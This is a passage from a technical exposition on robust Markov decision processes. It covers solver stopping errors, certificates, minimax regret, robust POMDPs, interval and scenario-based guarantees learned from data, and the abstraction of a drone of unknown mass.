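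The experiments compare the new algorithm with a method that lists the corners and solves the resulting game, with a time limit of 120 seconds. On random models and an inventory problem, where the number of possible outcomes grows with the model, the list-based method ran out of time at a few hundred states. The new algorithm solved instances about ten times as large, including inventory models with about 1,200 states. On a grid world where each move has at most three outcomes, the list-based method was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states. The two methods gave the same values on every benchmark, so the better choice depends on the number of outcomes per action. All of these models are tiny compared with the largest that model checkers handle when the probabilities are exact.

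### When the solver is wrong

A guarantee also depends on the program that computes it. Value iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than a small amount in a sweep, but small changes can add up. Suppose a worn pump recovers with probability 0.0004 each second, breaks down for good with probability 0.0004, and otherwise stays worn. Its probability of eventually breaking down is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and if it stops as soon as changes are below 0.001, it stops after one sweep and reports 0.0004. After every sweep, the remaining error is about 1,250 times the latest change.

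This error matters more for some specifications than for others. Values that start at 0 approach the true ones from below. If the specification requires the robot to reach the dock with probability at least 0.9, a computed value of 0.9 or more is therefore enough at any sweep, apart from rounding errors. Stopping early can only cause the program to miss a guarantee that holds. If the specification limits the probability of failure, stopping early makes the system look safer than it is. With discounted rewards, the error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the latest change, so a program can calculate when to stop, but reach-avoid tasks usually have no discount.

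Interval iteration solves the problem by computing a second set of values, which start at 1 and approach the true values from above. The true value always lies between the two sets, and the program stops when they are close enough. The table gives both bounds at the foot of the ramp in the worst case.

| Sweeps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
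| 3 | 0.77 | 0.895 |

After three sweeps, the upper bound already proves that the ramp cannot guarantee 0.9, and after ten the gap is below 0.001.

The upper bounds can stay too high if the controller can remain within a group of states forever. If the robot can also wait at the start, waiting has the same value as the start itself, so an upper bound of 1 never falls. The program must first find these groups, merge each into a single state and remove the actions that stay inside it. If every model in the uncertainty set has the same possible transitions, the groups are the same in all of them.

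Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration for a while, adds a small margin to the results, and checks whether another sweep would raise any of the increased values. If none would rise, the increased values are valid upper bounds.

A solver can also output a certificate, a set of numbers that another program can check regardless of how the solver found them. To prove an upper bound, the solver gives each state a number such that one sweep of the robust Bellman equation would not raise any of them. For the robot, 0.90 at the start and 0.88 at the foot of the ramp meet this condition. At the start, the corridor gives 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.90 and the route to the ramp gives 0.88. At the foot of the ramp, the worst climb gives 0.44 + 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.88. Therefore, no policy can guarantee more than 0.90 from the start.

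A certificate for a lower bound needs a policy, values that do not decrease in a sweep under that policy, and proof that the policy does not loop forever. Without this proof, a policy that keeps the robot waiting at the start could be certified with a value of 1, because that value does not decrease in a sweep even though the robot never arrives. The corridor policy does not loop forever, because each attempt ends the run with probability 0.80.

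The checker needs only one pass and can use exact fractions, whereas solvers usually round their numbers. It can also be a much shorter program than the solver, which makes it easier to verify. If the engineers gave both programs the wrong model, the checker can't detect the mistake.

### Software

In a late 2024 survey, Suilen and colleagues described general software for robust MDPs as still relatively limited. PRISM and Storm both supported basic model checking of interval MDPs. PRISM was slightly more advanced, for instance in helping users write the models, while Storm had better support for parametric MDPs. IntervalMDP.jl, a Julia package, was among the newer tools built for interval models. The survey listed features still to be added, including L1 sets, *s*-rectangular sets, and a wider choice of objectives, such as discounted rewards and temporal logic.

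An engineer with an interval model and a reach-avoid task can use established software. PRISM was the only entrant in the robust decision-making category of Andriushchenko and colleagues' 2023 comparison of verification tools, although entry was voluntary and other tools may have had some support for these problems. Work on other uncertainty sets and objectives often comes with its own research code, such as the Python implementation Asadi and colleagues used for their experiments.

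### Worst case or least regret

A common complaint about worst-case planning is that it wastes performance in every model except the worst. Suppose the chance of a fall on the ramp is between 0.01 and 0.06. The ramp then succeeds with probability between 0.88 and 0.98, and the corridor with probability 0.90. A worst-case planner chooses the corridor, whose success probability is 0.02 higher than the ramp's in the worst model but 0.08 lower in the best.

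Minimax regret compares each policy with the best policy for the same model. If *V*\*(*P*) is the best value any policy achieves in model *P*, and *V*<sub>π</sub>(*P*) is the value of policy π, the criterion is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \big[V^{*}(P)-V_{\pi}(P)\big]$$

The largest regret is 0.08 for the corridor, when the ramp is at its safest, and 0.02 for the ramp, when the ramp is at its most dangerous, so the ramp is the better choice under this criterion. A robot that chose the ramp with probability 0.8 and the corridor otherwise would reduce the largest regret to 0.016.

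However, a small regret does not imply a high probability of success. The ramp policy is never more than 0.02 below the best possible result, but it may succeed with probability 0.88 when the specification requires 0.9. In a building where no policy could succeed with probability above 0.30, a policy that reached 0.29 would have almost no regret. To check a safety requirement, the engineer needs the worst-case probability of success.

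The complaint is stronger when several policies meet the requirement. If the specification required only 0.88, both routes would satisfy it in every model, and the ramp's success probability could be up to 0.08 higher than the corridor's. Maximising the guarantee would still select the corridor, even though its higher guarantee is not needed. An engineer can avoid this by treating the worst-case value as a constraint and using regret, or performance in the nominal model, to choose among the policies that meet it.

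Regret is also harder to compute. Changing one transition probability alters both the value of the policy and the value of the best alternative, which may take a different route. The model with the largest regret therefore need not combine the worst distribution at each state, and the state-by-state minimum in the robust Bellman equation doesn't find it, even for a rectangular set.

### Policies that must also be simple

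Engineers may want a policy that is small enough to read, or one that takes the same action in all states that produce the same sensor readings. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents SMPMC, a method that searches for policies that obey such constraints and also meet a threshold in every model on a finite list.

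A satisfiability solver, which searches for choices that meet a set of logical conditions, builds the policy piece by piece. After each choice, Storm treats everything still undecided as free and computes the best value still possible. If that value is below the threshold, the solver discards every policy that shares the choices made so far. Once the solver has a complete policy, it looks for a model on the list in which the policy fails. If it finds one, it adds the failure to its conditions and searches again. Given enough time, the search ends with either a policy that works in every model or a proof that none exists.

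Heck and colleagues tested SMPMC on 372 benchmarks, with a limit of 30 minutes each, and it solved 262. The table compares it with the best alternative in each class. A decision tree is a policy written as a sequence of simple tests. Some of the tasks require a system design instead of a policy.

| Task | Benchmarks | SMPMC | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree that works in every model | 112 | 77 | 24 |
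| Small decision tree or cost limit, one model | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Policy or design that works in every model | 82 | 43 | 43 |
| Policy or design for one model | 106 | 88 | 86 |

SMPMC's large lead in the first row is over a baseline that Heck and colleagues wrote themselves because they knew of no existing tool for the problem. In the other rows, SMPMC roughly matches PAYNT, a specialised synthesis tool. The two tools are partly complementary, since each solved 16 benchmarks in the third row that no other method solved.

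In one benchmark, a robot has to collect four rocks on a six-by-six grid, and the models differ in where the rocks are. Earlier researchers knew that a single policy could succeed in every model, but their algorithm did not find such a policy. SMPMC found one, a decision tree with only five nodes. The robot slips to the left of its intended direction with probability 0.1, and the policy uses these slips to spiral through the grid until it has visited every cell.

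### Controllers that cannot see the full state

Except in the two-door example, the controller has so far known which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives only an observation, which may be the same in several states. The robot facing two doors can't observe which floor plan the builders followed, so its best action depends on which doors it has already tried. The controller can summarise its history as a belief, a probability for each possible state. Even a small POMDP can produce infinitely many beliefs, so value iteration can no longer use a finite table with one entry per belief.

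If the task has no fixed time limit, computing an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance, even when every probability is known exactly. Jansen points out that the best action can depend on the whole history of observations, so an optimal policy may need infinite memory.

Researchers therefore often look for controllers with limited memory. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states. For each memory state and observation, it specifies an action and the next memory state. In the door example, the two memory states "left not tried" and "left failed" are enough. Once the controller is fixed, the model contains no more choices of action, only chance, so a model checker can compute the probability of success. If the model has probability intervals, the inner minimisation gives a worst-case bound, as it does for any other fixed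 policy.

Finding a good finite-state controller is the harder part. Jansen describes a method he developed with Carr and others, which starts by training a recurrent neural network, a type that carries information from one step to the next. The method extracts a finite-state controller from the network and checks it against the temporal-logic specification. If the check fails, the model checker's diagnosis shows where to refine the controller or retrain the network. Jansen reports that this produced verified policies for POMDPs with up to millions of states, a thousand times more than comparable approaches could handle.

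The guarantee applies to the extracted controller, so the engineers must deploy that controller. The network only generates candidates, and its errors cannot invalidate a successful check. A suitable controller may exist even if the search fails.

Jansen's example of planning under both partial observation and model uncertainty is the spacecraft mentioned earlier, which has to avoid other objects in orbit. The planner advises a human operator on when to change orbit. The spacecraft can follow any of a set of natural trajectories around the Earth without using fuel. Since the planner can't observe the spacecraft's exact position, it needs memory to predict the position from the past trajectory. Jansen compares models with low, medium and high uncertainty to illustrate how the policies become more cautious as uncertainty increases, but gives no figures for collisions or fuel.

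The spacecraft model is a robust POMDP, which combines hidden states with an uncertainty set. Its guarantee can depend on whether the true probabilities are fixed or can change. In a fully observable rectangular model, the two assumptions give the same guarantee under the conditions Iyengar described, but Suilen and colleagues cite work by Bovy and others showing that the assumptions can give different values in robust POMDPs. A guarantee computed for fixed but unknown probabilities therefore may not hold if the probabilities drift.

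*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nature can choose again from the uncertainty set at every step. It proves that solving a robust POMDP is equivalent to solving a two-player stochastic game in which the players may not see the full state. Translating the POMDP into a game allows existing game algorithms to solve it, and translating in the other direction shows that the known limits of those algorithms also apply to robust POMDPs. The proof assumes that the input lists every corner of each uncertainty set, so the input can be very long even if the translation is fast.

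The table gives the results when nature has full observation and the controller has only partial observation. "Certain" means that every possible run succeeds, and "arbitrarily close to one" means that for any ε > 0, some controller succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. EXPTIME-complete problems are solvable but can take exponential time.

| Task | Certain success | Probability one | Arbitrarily close to one | At least a given probability |
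|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a hazard for ever | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Reach a target | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Visit a target again and again | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Visit a hazard only finitely often | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

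Deciding whether a controller can reach a target with probability one is already EXPTIME-complete for ordinary POMDPs, and adding an uncertainty set does not raise the complexity class. If nature's view is also limited, it is an open problem whether this question is decidable, or whether it is decidable when the controller must visit the target infinitely often.

A specification such as "reach the dock with probability at least 0.9" belongs in the last column, so no algorithm can decide for every robust POMDP whether some controller meets it. A model checker can still verify a given finite-state controller. A search of all controllers with, say, two memory states may also prove that none of them meets the specification, but a controller with three memory states might still meet it.

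## Learning the set of models from data

Every example so far has taken its uncertainty set as given. For instance, we put the ramp's chance of a fall between 0.04 and 0.06 without explaining where those figures came from. Engineers usually estimate such figures from records of what happened each time the system took an action. The guarantee then depends on how much data they have and how they collected it.

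### From counts to intervals

For a given state and action, let *N* be the number of times the system took the action, and *k* the number of times it then moved to a particular next state. The frequency *k*/*N* is an estimate of the true probability *p*. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely the frequency is to be far from *p*:

$$\Pr\left(\left|\tfrac{k}{N}-p\right|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^{2}}$$

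Engineers who accept an error rate of γ set the right-hand side equal to γ and solve for ε:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

The interval from *k*/*N* − ε to *k*/*N* + ε then contains *p* with probability at least 1 − γ. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many trials.

An interval MDP contains the true MDP only if every interval contains its true value. The probability that at least one of *n* intervals misses its true value is at most the sum of their individual miss probabilities, even if the misses tend to happen together. Engineers therefore compute each interval with an error rate of γ/*n*, so that the true MDP lies inside the interval MDP with probability at least 1 − γ. As Parker explains, the guarantee from robust value iteration then holds for the real system with the same confidence.

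This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. "Probably" refers to the confidence, 1 − γ, and "approximately" to the width of the intervals.

Dividing γ has little effect on the width of the intervals because γ is inside a logarithm. At 95% confidence, a model with a million unknown transitions needs intervals only about twice as wide as a model with two, given the same number of trials per action. Running the trials is the demanding part, since every action in every state needs its own.

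### A short route and a long one

Suppose a robot can take a short route, which has succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, or a long one, which has succeeded in 1,740 of 2,000. To be 95% confident that both routes' true success probabilities lie within their estimated intervals, we give each interval an error rate of 0.025.

| Route | Estimate | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.57 to 1 |
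| Long | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.84 to 0.90 |

A controller computed from the nominal model takes the short route, because the model gives it a 0.90 probability of success, compared with 0.87 for the long route. A robust controller compares the lower bounds and takes the long route, which guarantees 0.84 instead of 0.57. The short route may still be better, since its true probability of success could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1. If it kept succeeding nine times in ten, its lower bound would exceed the long route's after about 550 trials.

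The 0.84 is a probability of success, so on average at least 84 of every 100 trips on the long route succeed. The 95% is confidence in the data. If many teams each collected records of this size and computed intervals this way, at least 95% of them would get two intervals that both contained the true values. The other teams would have a false guarantee and could not tell from their records.

The engineers can raise the confidence without changing the robot. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bounds fall to 0.82 for the long route and 0.44 for the short one. More data would let the engineers recover the better bounds at this confidence, but it would not make either route safer.

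The confidence applies to the whole model, so the bounds hold for every policy at once. The engineers can therefore use the same records both to choose a policy and to certify it.

Guarantees from small samples can be very weak. The delivery robot's fifty climbs of the ramp produced 23 arrivals, two falls and 25 returns to the foot. At 95% joint confidence, the interval for each outcome's probability has a half-width of 0.22. In the worst case, a climb reaches the dock with probability 0.24 and ends in a fall with probability 0.26, so the guaranteed probability of eventually reaching the dock is only about 0.48, compared with the nominal 0.92. Narrowing the interval for a fall to 0.05 ± 0.01 would take about 24,000 climbs.

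Part of this weakness comes from the inequality, which gives the same width whether the frequency is 0.5 or 0.04, even though frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less. Clopper–Pearson intervals reflect this because they are computed from the exact distribution of the counts. They raise the ramp's guarantee to about 0.64, and fewer than 3,000 climbs would be enough for the narrower range. On the two routes they give lower bounds of 0.65 and 0.85, so the robust controller still takes the long one.

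*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses another formula for counts, the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction. This interval is also much narrower than Hoeffding's, but it relies on a normal approximation. Clopper–Pearson intervals always have at least their stated confidence, so they are safer when the proof has to be exact.

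### Rare events and untried actions

The choice of interval matters most when failures are rare. Suppose engineers want to show with 95% confidence that a step fails with probability below 0.001, and never observe a failure. A one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million trials. The exact calculation requires 2,995, because a step that failed with probability 0.001 would pass that many trials in a row with probability just under 0.05. A step that fails once in 2,000 tries meets the requirement but still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials, and the engineers would then need to run more trials.

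The usual methods assume that engineers know which transitions are possible and need only learn their probabilities, so the intervals don't cover an outcome that is missing from the model. These methods often replace a lower bound of zero with a small positive number, because interval MDPs usually require positive lower bounds. If that number is 0.0001 and the true probability is 0.000001, the interval excludes the true probability however much data the engineers collect.

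An action that the system has never tried has no observed outcome frequencies, so the probability of each possible outcome gets the interval from 0 to 1. If one of those outcomes is a hazard, the worst-case model gives it probability 1. A robust controller therefore avoids the action and never collects the data that might show it to be safe. To get that data, somebody has to try the action deliberately, in a simulator or under supervision.

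### Whether the trials are independent

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent trials with the same probability of success. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so engineers can split a recorded run into separate trials for each state and action. This stops working if the recorded state omits something that affects the next state. For example, if all 20 trips on the short route took place on one quiet Sunday, engineers could learn little from them about a working day. The calculation would still give 95% confidence because it counts the trips as 20 independent trials.

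The formula for ε applies to a number of trials fixed in advance. If engineers recompute the interval after every batch and stop as soon as the guarantee is high enough, each check adds another chance of error, and the overall error rate can exceed 0.05. One remedy is to divide the error rate among the checks as well as the routes. With 20 planned checks on two routes, each interval gets an error rate of 0.05/40, which makes it about 30% wider. An algorithm that uses early results to decide which actions to try next needs a similar correction, because the number of trials of each action then depends on the data.

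### Learning while exploring

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) alternate between robust planning and data collection. Their algorithm starts with the interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 for the probability of every uncertain transition. It computes a robust policy and its worst-case value, explores the environment, updates the intervals, and repeats. The method is called "anytime" learning because engineers can stop at any time and use the latest robust policy.

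To explore, the algorithm uses a different policy, the one that would perform best if the true probabilities were the most favourable ones in the intervals. This policy tends to favour actions with wide intervals because they might turn out very well, so the algorithm tries them and learns more about them. This works in a simulator, but on a real robot it could mean trying the ramp precisely because nobody knows how often the robot falls there.

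The method's own intervals do not come from Hoeffding's inequality. Each interval has a strength, the number of imaginary past trials that it counts for. If a bound is *b* and its strength is *n*, then *k* successes in *N* new trials change the bound to

$$b'=\frac{n\,b+k}{n+N}$$

The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper value for the strength, initially 5 and 10. It uses the upper value when the new frequencies agree with the current intervals and the lower value when they conflict, so conflicting data have more influence. After each update, it adds *N* to both values.

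Applied in one batch to the two routes, this rule gives intervals of 0.60 to 0.93 for the short route and 0.866 to 0.871 for the long route. The long route's interval is about 13 times narrower than the Hoeffding interval from the same 2,000 trials. However, chance alone makes a frequency from 2,000 trials vary by about 0.0075 either way. If the long route's true probability of success were 0.87, intervals this narrow would contain it in only about a quarter of repeated experiments.

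The narrower intervals therefore have no coverage guarantee. They converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, provided the environment stays fixed, but the worst-case value computed from them at any moment is only a prediction. Schnitzer and colleagues likewise say that this family of methods does not formally guarantee that the intervals contain the true model.

Suilen and colleagues compared the method with three others in six simulated environments, including a slippery grid, an aircraft trying to avoid a collision, and a choice among 99 gambling machines. One used a single estimate of each probability. Another used PAC intervals with an error rate of 0.01. The third took its intervals from UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but computed robust policies from them to make the comparison fairer. They ran each experiment 100 times.

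The new method was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment, but PAC intervals did about as well on the grid and on a chain of 30 states. In the chain, the best action moves one state forward with probability 0.95 and returns to the start otherwise. Bad early estimates made all three interval methods choose wrong actions for a time. The new method and the PAC intervals recovered within about 100 runs, while UCRL2 needed about 100,000.

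In a betting game where each bet won with probability 0.2, single estimates led to a worse policy and took almost 10,000 runs to recover. They also tended to overestimate the policy's performance in the true environment, while the interval methods usually underestimated it.

The comparison with PAC intervals needs some caution because the paper's printed formula divides the half-width by the number of transitions, although the proof requires dividing the error rate. The formula also centres the intervals on estimates that a prior pulls towards equal probabilities, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the raw frequencies. If the software used the same formula, its PAC intervals were too narrow for the stated confidence, and learning would have been slower with intervals wide enough to meet it.

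### When the environment changes

PAC intervals assume that the probabilities stay fixed while the engineers collect data. If a new floor surface lowers the long route's probability of success from 0.87 to 0.70, the first 2,000 trials no longer apply. Pooling them with 2,000 new trials would produce a narrow interval around 0.785 that contains neither probability.

The anytime method can adapt, but a long history slows it down. Suppose 70 of the first 100 trips on the new floor succeed. The interval moves only from 0.866–0.871 to 0.858–0.863, because the old data still count for about 2,000 trials. If the engineers cap the strength of the old data at 100 trials, the same trips move the interval to about 0.78.

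Suilen and colleagues tested such caps by swapping the probabilities in the chain, at points ranging from 100 to 100,000 runs, so that the best action became the worst. Only their method found the optimal policy both before and after the change, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. They left PAC intervals out of this test because the guarantee is meaningless when the underlying probabilities change. A cap also limits how precise the method can become in an environment that does not change.

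### Environments drawn at random

Weather varies in a different way, because a drone may meet the same wind throughout one flight and a different wind the next day. Suppose its route succeeds with probability 0.99 on nine days in ten and 0.50 on the tenth. Records pooled over many days would give a success rate of about 0.94. That figure is right for a flight on a random day, but it doesn't show that half the flights fail on one day in ten.

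An uncertain parametric MDP represents both kinds of randomness. Its parameters might include wind strength and direction. Nature draws their values from a probability distribution, which the engineers may not know, and each draw produces an ordinary MDP. For a policy π and a required performance *J*, the risk is the probability of drawing an environment where the policy performs worse than *J*:

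$$r(\pi,J)=\Pr\{\theta : J(\pi,\theta)<J\}$$

Here θ denotes the parameter values and *J*(π, θ) the performance of policy π under them. In the drone example, the policy's success probability falls below the required 0.95 on one day in ten, so its risk is 0.10.

The scenario approach, which Campi and Garatti developed for optimisation problems, bounds this risk by sampling environments. Suppose the engineers fix a policy, draw 300 environments independently and find that the policy meets its requirement in all of them. If its true risk were ε, the probability of 300 passes would be (1 − ε)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives

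$$\varepsilon = 1-0.01^{1/300}\approx 0.015$$

With 99% confidence, the policy fails its requirement in at most about 1.5% of new environments from the same distribution. The calculation does not depend on the number of states or parameters, or on the shape of the distribution.

The engineers may even set the required performance after the test, at the lowest value they observed. Suppose the policy falls below a certain performance level in 1.5% of environments. The lowest of 300 observed values can be above that level only if none of the 300 sampled environments is among the worst 1.5%, which has a probability of about 0.01.

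Engineers need a correction if they tune the policy on the same samples they use to test it, because a policy chosen for passing 300 tests may be overfitted to those tests. If they tried 100 candidate policies, all fixed in advance, and kept one that passed, they would have to divide the error rate by 100, which would raise the bound from 1.5% to about 3%. For a policy trained on sampled environments, the simplest solution is to test it on fresh ones. A guarantee based on an interval MDP needs no such correction because it holds for every policy at once.

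Rare environments are a problem here as well. If a dangerous storm occurs on one day in 500, there is a 55% chance that 300 sampled days include none. A policy that fails in every such storm, but on no other days, could then pass all the tests. The certificate would still be correct, because the policy's 0.2% failure rate is below the 1.5% bound. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 4,600 environments without a failure. The samples must also represent the days on which the drone will fly, so tests on summer days can't support a claim about winter, however many there are.

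Engineers can apply the same approach to sampled noise in continuous systems.

### Unknown environments from an unknown distribution

The calculation above assumes that the engineers can determine exactly how well the policy performs in each sampled environment. In practice, they would see only a limited number of flights each day. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues (TACAS 2025) accounts for both the unknown distribution of environments and the unknown transition probabilities in each one.

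The method divides the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set. It finds a policy from the training set, using any training method, including ones without guarantees. One option is to learn intervals for each training environment and merge them, so 0.6 to 0.7 in one environment and 0.8 to 0.9 in another become 0.6 to 0.9. The narrower intervals from anytime learning are acceptable at this stage because the certificate doesn't depend on them. Another option is meta reinforcement learning, which trains a policy across many environments to perform well in the worst of them.

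For each verification environment, the method collects sample runs and builds a PAC interval MDP, with the error rate divided among the unknown transitions. Model checking then gives a lower bound on the trained policy's performance in that environment. The lowest of these bounds is the guaranteed performance.

Some of the lower bounds may still be wrong. In the experiments, each interval MDP contained its true environment with confidence 99.99%, but the guaranteed probability that all 300 do is only about 97%, which is too low for a 99% guarantee. The proof therefore allows a few bounds to be invalid and counts those environments as possible failures of the policy. For 300 environments, this raises the bound on the risk from about 1.5% to 2.7%.

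Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks. They used up to a million runs in each environment and estimated the true risk from 1,000 fresh environments. The table gives four of the results. The certified value is the guarantee, and the true value is the policy's actual performance in the worst sampled environment, which the algorithm had no access to.

| Benchmark | True value | Certified value | Bound on risk | Observed risk |
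|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, probability of success | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft avoidance, probability of success | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle, probability of success | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting game, expected coins | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |

The guarantee gives 99% confidence that, in at least 97.3% of new environments, the drone reaches its target safely with probability at least 0.71. A flight in a randomly drawn environment therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.973 × 0.71, or about 0.69.

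The bound of 2.7% is higher than the observed risk of 0.3% because it must also cover engineers who happened to draw 300 unusually easy environments. The observed risk is close to what we would expect on average over all possible samples. If engineers draw 301 environments, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the last one is worse than the previous 300 with a probability of about 1/301, or 0.3%. Conformal prediction uses the same counting argument.

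A user who considers the worst samples too unlikely to matter can discard some of them, but this raises the bound on the risk. For the drone, discarding the worst five samples raised the bound to 5.2% and the observed risk to 2.3%. Discarding the worst ten raised them to 7.5% and 5.7%.

The close match between the certified and true values required 300 million runs, a million in each of 300 environments, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a real drone. With fewer runs, the guarantee would keep the same confidence, but the certified performance would be lower. If the data come from a simulator, the guarantee covers the simulator's distribution of environments, so the engineers need separate evidence that real weather resembles it.

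### Using what the transitions have in common

Engineers can also get tighter intervals from the same data when they know how the transition probabilities are related. In the simplest case, some of the probabilities are equal. Suppose a robot is equally likely to slip in each of ten identical corridors and has made 200 trips through each. Combining the records gives one estimate from 2,000 trips, with an interval about three times narrower than any single corridor's. But if one corridor is more slippery than the others, the combined interval may be wrong for all of them.

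A factored model divides the state into parts, such as the altitudes of several aircraft, and describes how each part changes. If each of five aircraft can climb, descend or stay level, a factored model needs three probabilities per aircraft, or 15 in total, while a table of joint outcomes needs 243. Every observation of one aircraft helps estimate its probabilities, regardless of what the others were doing. This reduction depends on the aircraft moving independently. If a gust can push two of them down together, multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong joint probability.

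The probability of a joint outcome is a product, so finding the worst case means searching over products of uncertain quantities. Parker describes the resulting sets as nonconvex and hard to solve. In work for the 2026 AAAI conference, he, Schnitzer and Abate introduce several relaxations, which replace the original set with a larger one that is easier to search, but the resulting guarantee is more cautious.

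*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) extends the idea to transitions whose probabilities differ but depend on shared unknown quantities. One example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a message arrives is a weighted sum of the channels' unknown reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂, with known weights that depend on the rover's position.

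Suppose a message at position A arrives with probability 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, and the interval learned from data for this probability is 0.80 to 0.84. At position B, only the first channel works, and the learned interval for θ₁ is 0.90 to 0.94. At position C, where the rover has never been, only the second channel works. Ordinary interval learning would give the probability at C an interval of 0 to 1. But the intervals at A and B imply that θ₂ is between 0.66 and 0.78, so the engineers can bound the probability at C without any data from there.

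In general, each interval learned from data rules out some parameter values, and the values that satisfy all the intervals form a region. If the formulas are correct and the intervals have 99.9% joint confidence, the region contains the true parameters with at least that confidence.

Because the shared parameters link many states, the method offers three larger sets that an algorithm can handle state by state:

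| Set | What nature may choose | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular | Any parameters in the region, separately for each state and action | An optimisation for every state and action in every sweep |
| Expression-wise | Any probability in a tightened interval for each formula | Two optimisations per formula, done once |
| Parameter-wise | Any probability consistent with a separate range for each parameter | Two optimisations per parameter, done once |

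The rectangular set is the tightest of the three. The parameter-wise set is quick to build but can be looser than the original intervals. In the rover example, it keeps only the ranges for θ₁ and θ₂, which allow a probability at A from 0.78 to 0.86, although the data had already narrowed that probability to between 0.80 and 0.84. Formulas that multiply parameters need another approximation, which replaces each product with linear bounds that enclose it.

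The experiments used 100,000 runs per model and 99.9% confidence. For each set of models, Schnitzer and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the value of the true model's optimal policy. The table shows the largest version of four benchmarks. The baseline already combined the data for transitions with identical formulas.

| Benchmark | Baseline intervals | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise | Rectangular |
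|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.550 to 0.928 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.769 to 0.838 |
| Mars rover | 0 to 0.877 | 0.044 to 0.922 | 0.599 to 0.635 | Over 2 hours |
| Betting game | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Parallel betting | 13 to 110 | 25.4 to 31.7 | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours |

For the rover, the baseline guaranteed nothing, whereas the expression-wise set guaranteed a success probability of about 0.60 from the same data and took only slightly longer to compute. This set gave the best balance of tightness and speed in most cases, but its computation timed out on parallel betting, which has more than 185,000 different formulas. In a second experiment, each method used its current model to decide what to explore next, and the rectangular set needed up to ten times fewer runs than the baseline to reach the same guarantee.

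The method can also reveal a mistake in the formulas. Suppose the rover visits position C and the data put the probability there between 0.50 and 0.60. The other positions imply a range from 0.66 to 0.78, so no value of θ₂ fits both and the region is empty. At 99.9% confidence, this happens with probability at most 0.001 if the formulas are correct, so an empty region is strong evidence that the formulas are wrong. The engineers can then return to the original intervals, which don't depend on the formulas.

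A nonempty region gives much less reassurance. For example, a ridge near position C might block part of the second channel's signal, making the true probability there 0.40. Until the rover visits C, nothing in the data contradicts the formula, and the method certifies a probability of at least 0.66 there.

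## Continuous systems: building a finite model with bounded error

A drone's position and speed can take any value in a range, so no table can list all its states. Engineers instead build an abstraction, a finite model in which each state stands for a small region of the continuous space. The model gives each transition probability as an interval wide enough to cover the error from this simplification. Robust value iteration can then compute a policy with a guarantee for the finite model, and under certain conditions that guarantee also holds for the drone.

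### A drone of unknown mass

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, start from a linear equation for the next state:

$$x_{k+1}=A(m)\,x_k+B(m)\,u_k+\eta_k$$

Here *x*<sub>k</sub> is the state at step *k*, *u*<sub>k</sub> is the control input, η<sub>k</sub> is random noise, and *m* is a parameter that the engineers don't know exactly. In their main example, a drone flies along a line. Its state consists of its position *p* and speed *v*, its input is a force between −5 and 5, and *m* is its mass. Without the noise, a step of length τ changes the state as follows:

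$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\tau v_k+\frac{\tau^2}{2m}u_k,\qquad v_{k+1}=\Big(1-\frac{0.1\,\tau}{m}\Big)v_k+\frac{\tau}{m}u_k$$

The noise represents wind, which engineers can sample. They know only that the mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, and have no reason to think one value more likely than another. The method therefore models the wind as random and allows the mass to take any value in that range, without assigning probabilities to those values.

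Suppose a step lasts one second and the drone, flying at speed 4, applies its full force of 5. If it weighs 1 kg, its next speed is 0.9 × 4 + 5 = 8.6. At 1.25 kg the next speed is about 7.7, and at 0.75 kg it is about 10.1. If the specification forbids speeds of 10 or more, a controller computed for a 1 kg drone could choose this force, which would push a 0.75 kg drone over the limit.

### Regions and actions

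The first step is to divide the continuous space into regions. For the drone, Badings and colleagues used a grid of 24 × 20 cells, covering positions from −10 to 14 and speeds from −10 to 10. Each cell becomes a state of the finite model. One more state stands for everything outside the grid, and a run that enters it stays there. Cell edges must line up with the edges of the goal and the hazards so that no state is partly safe and partly unsafe.

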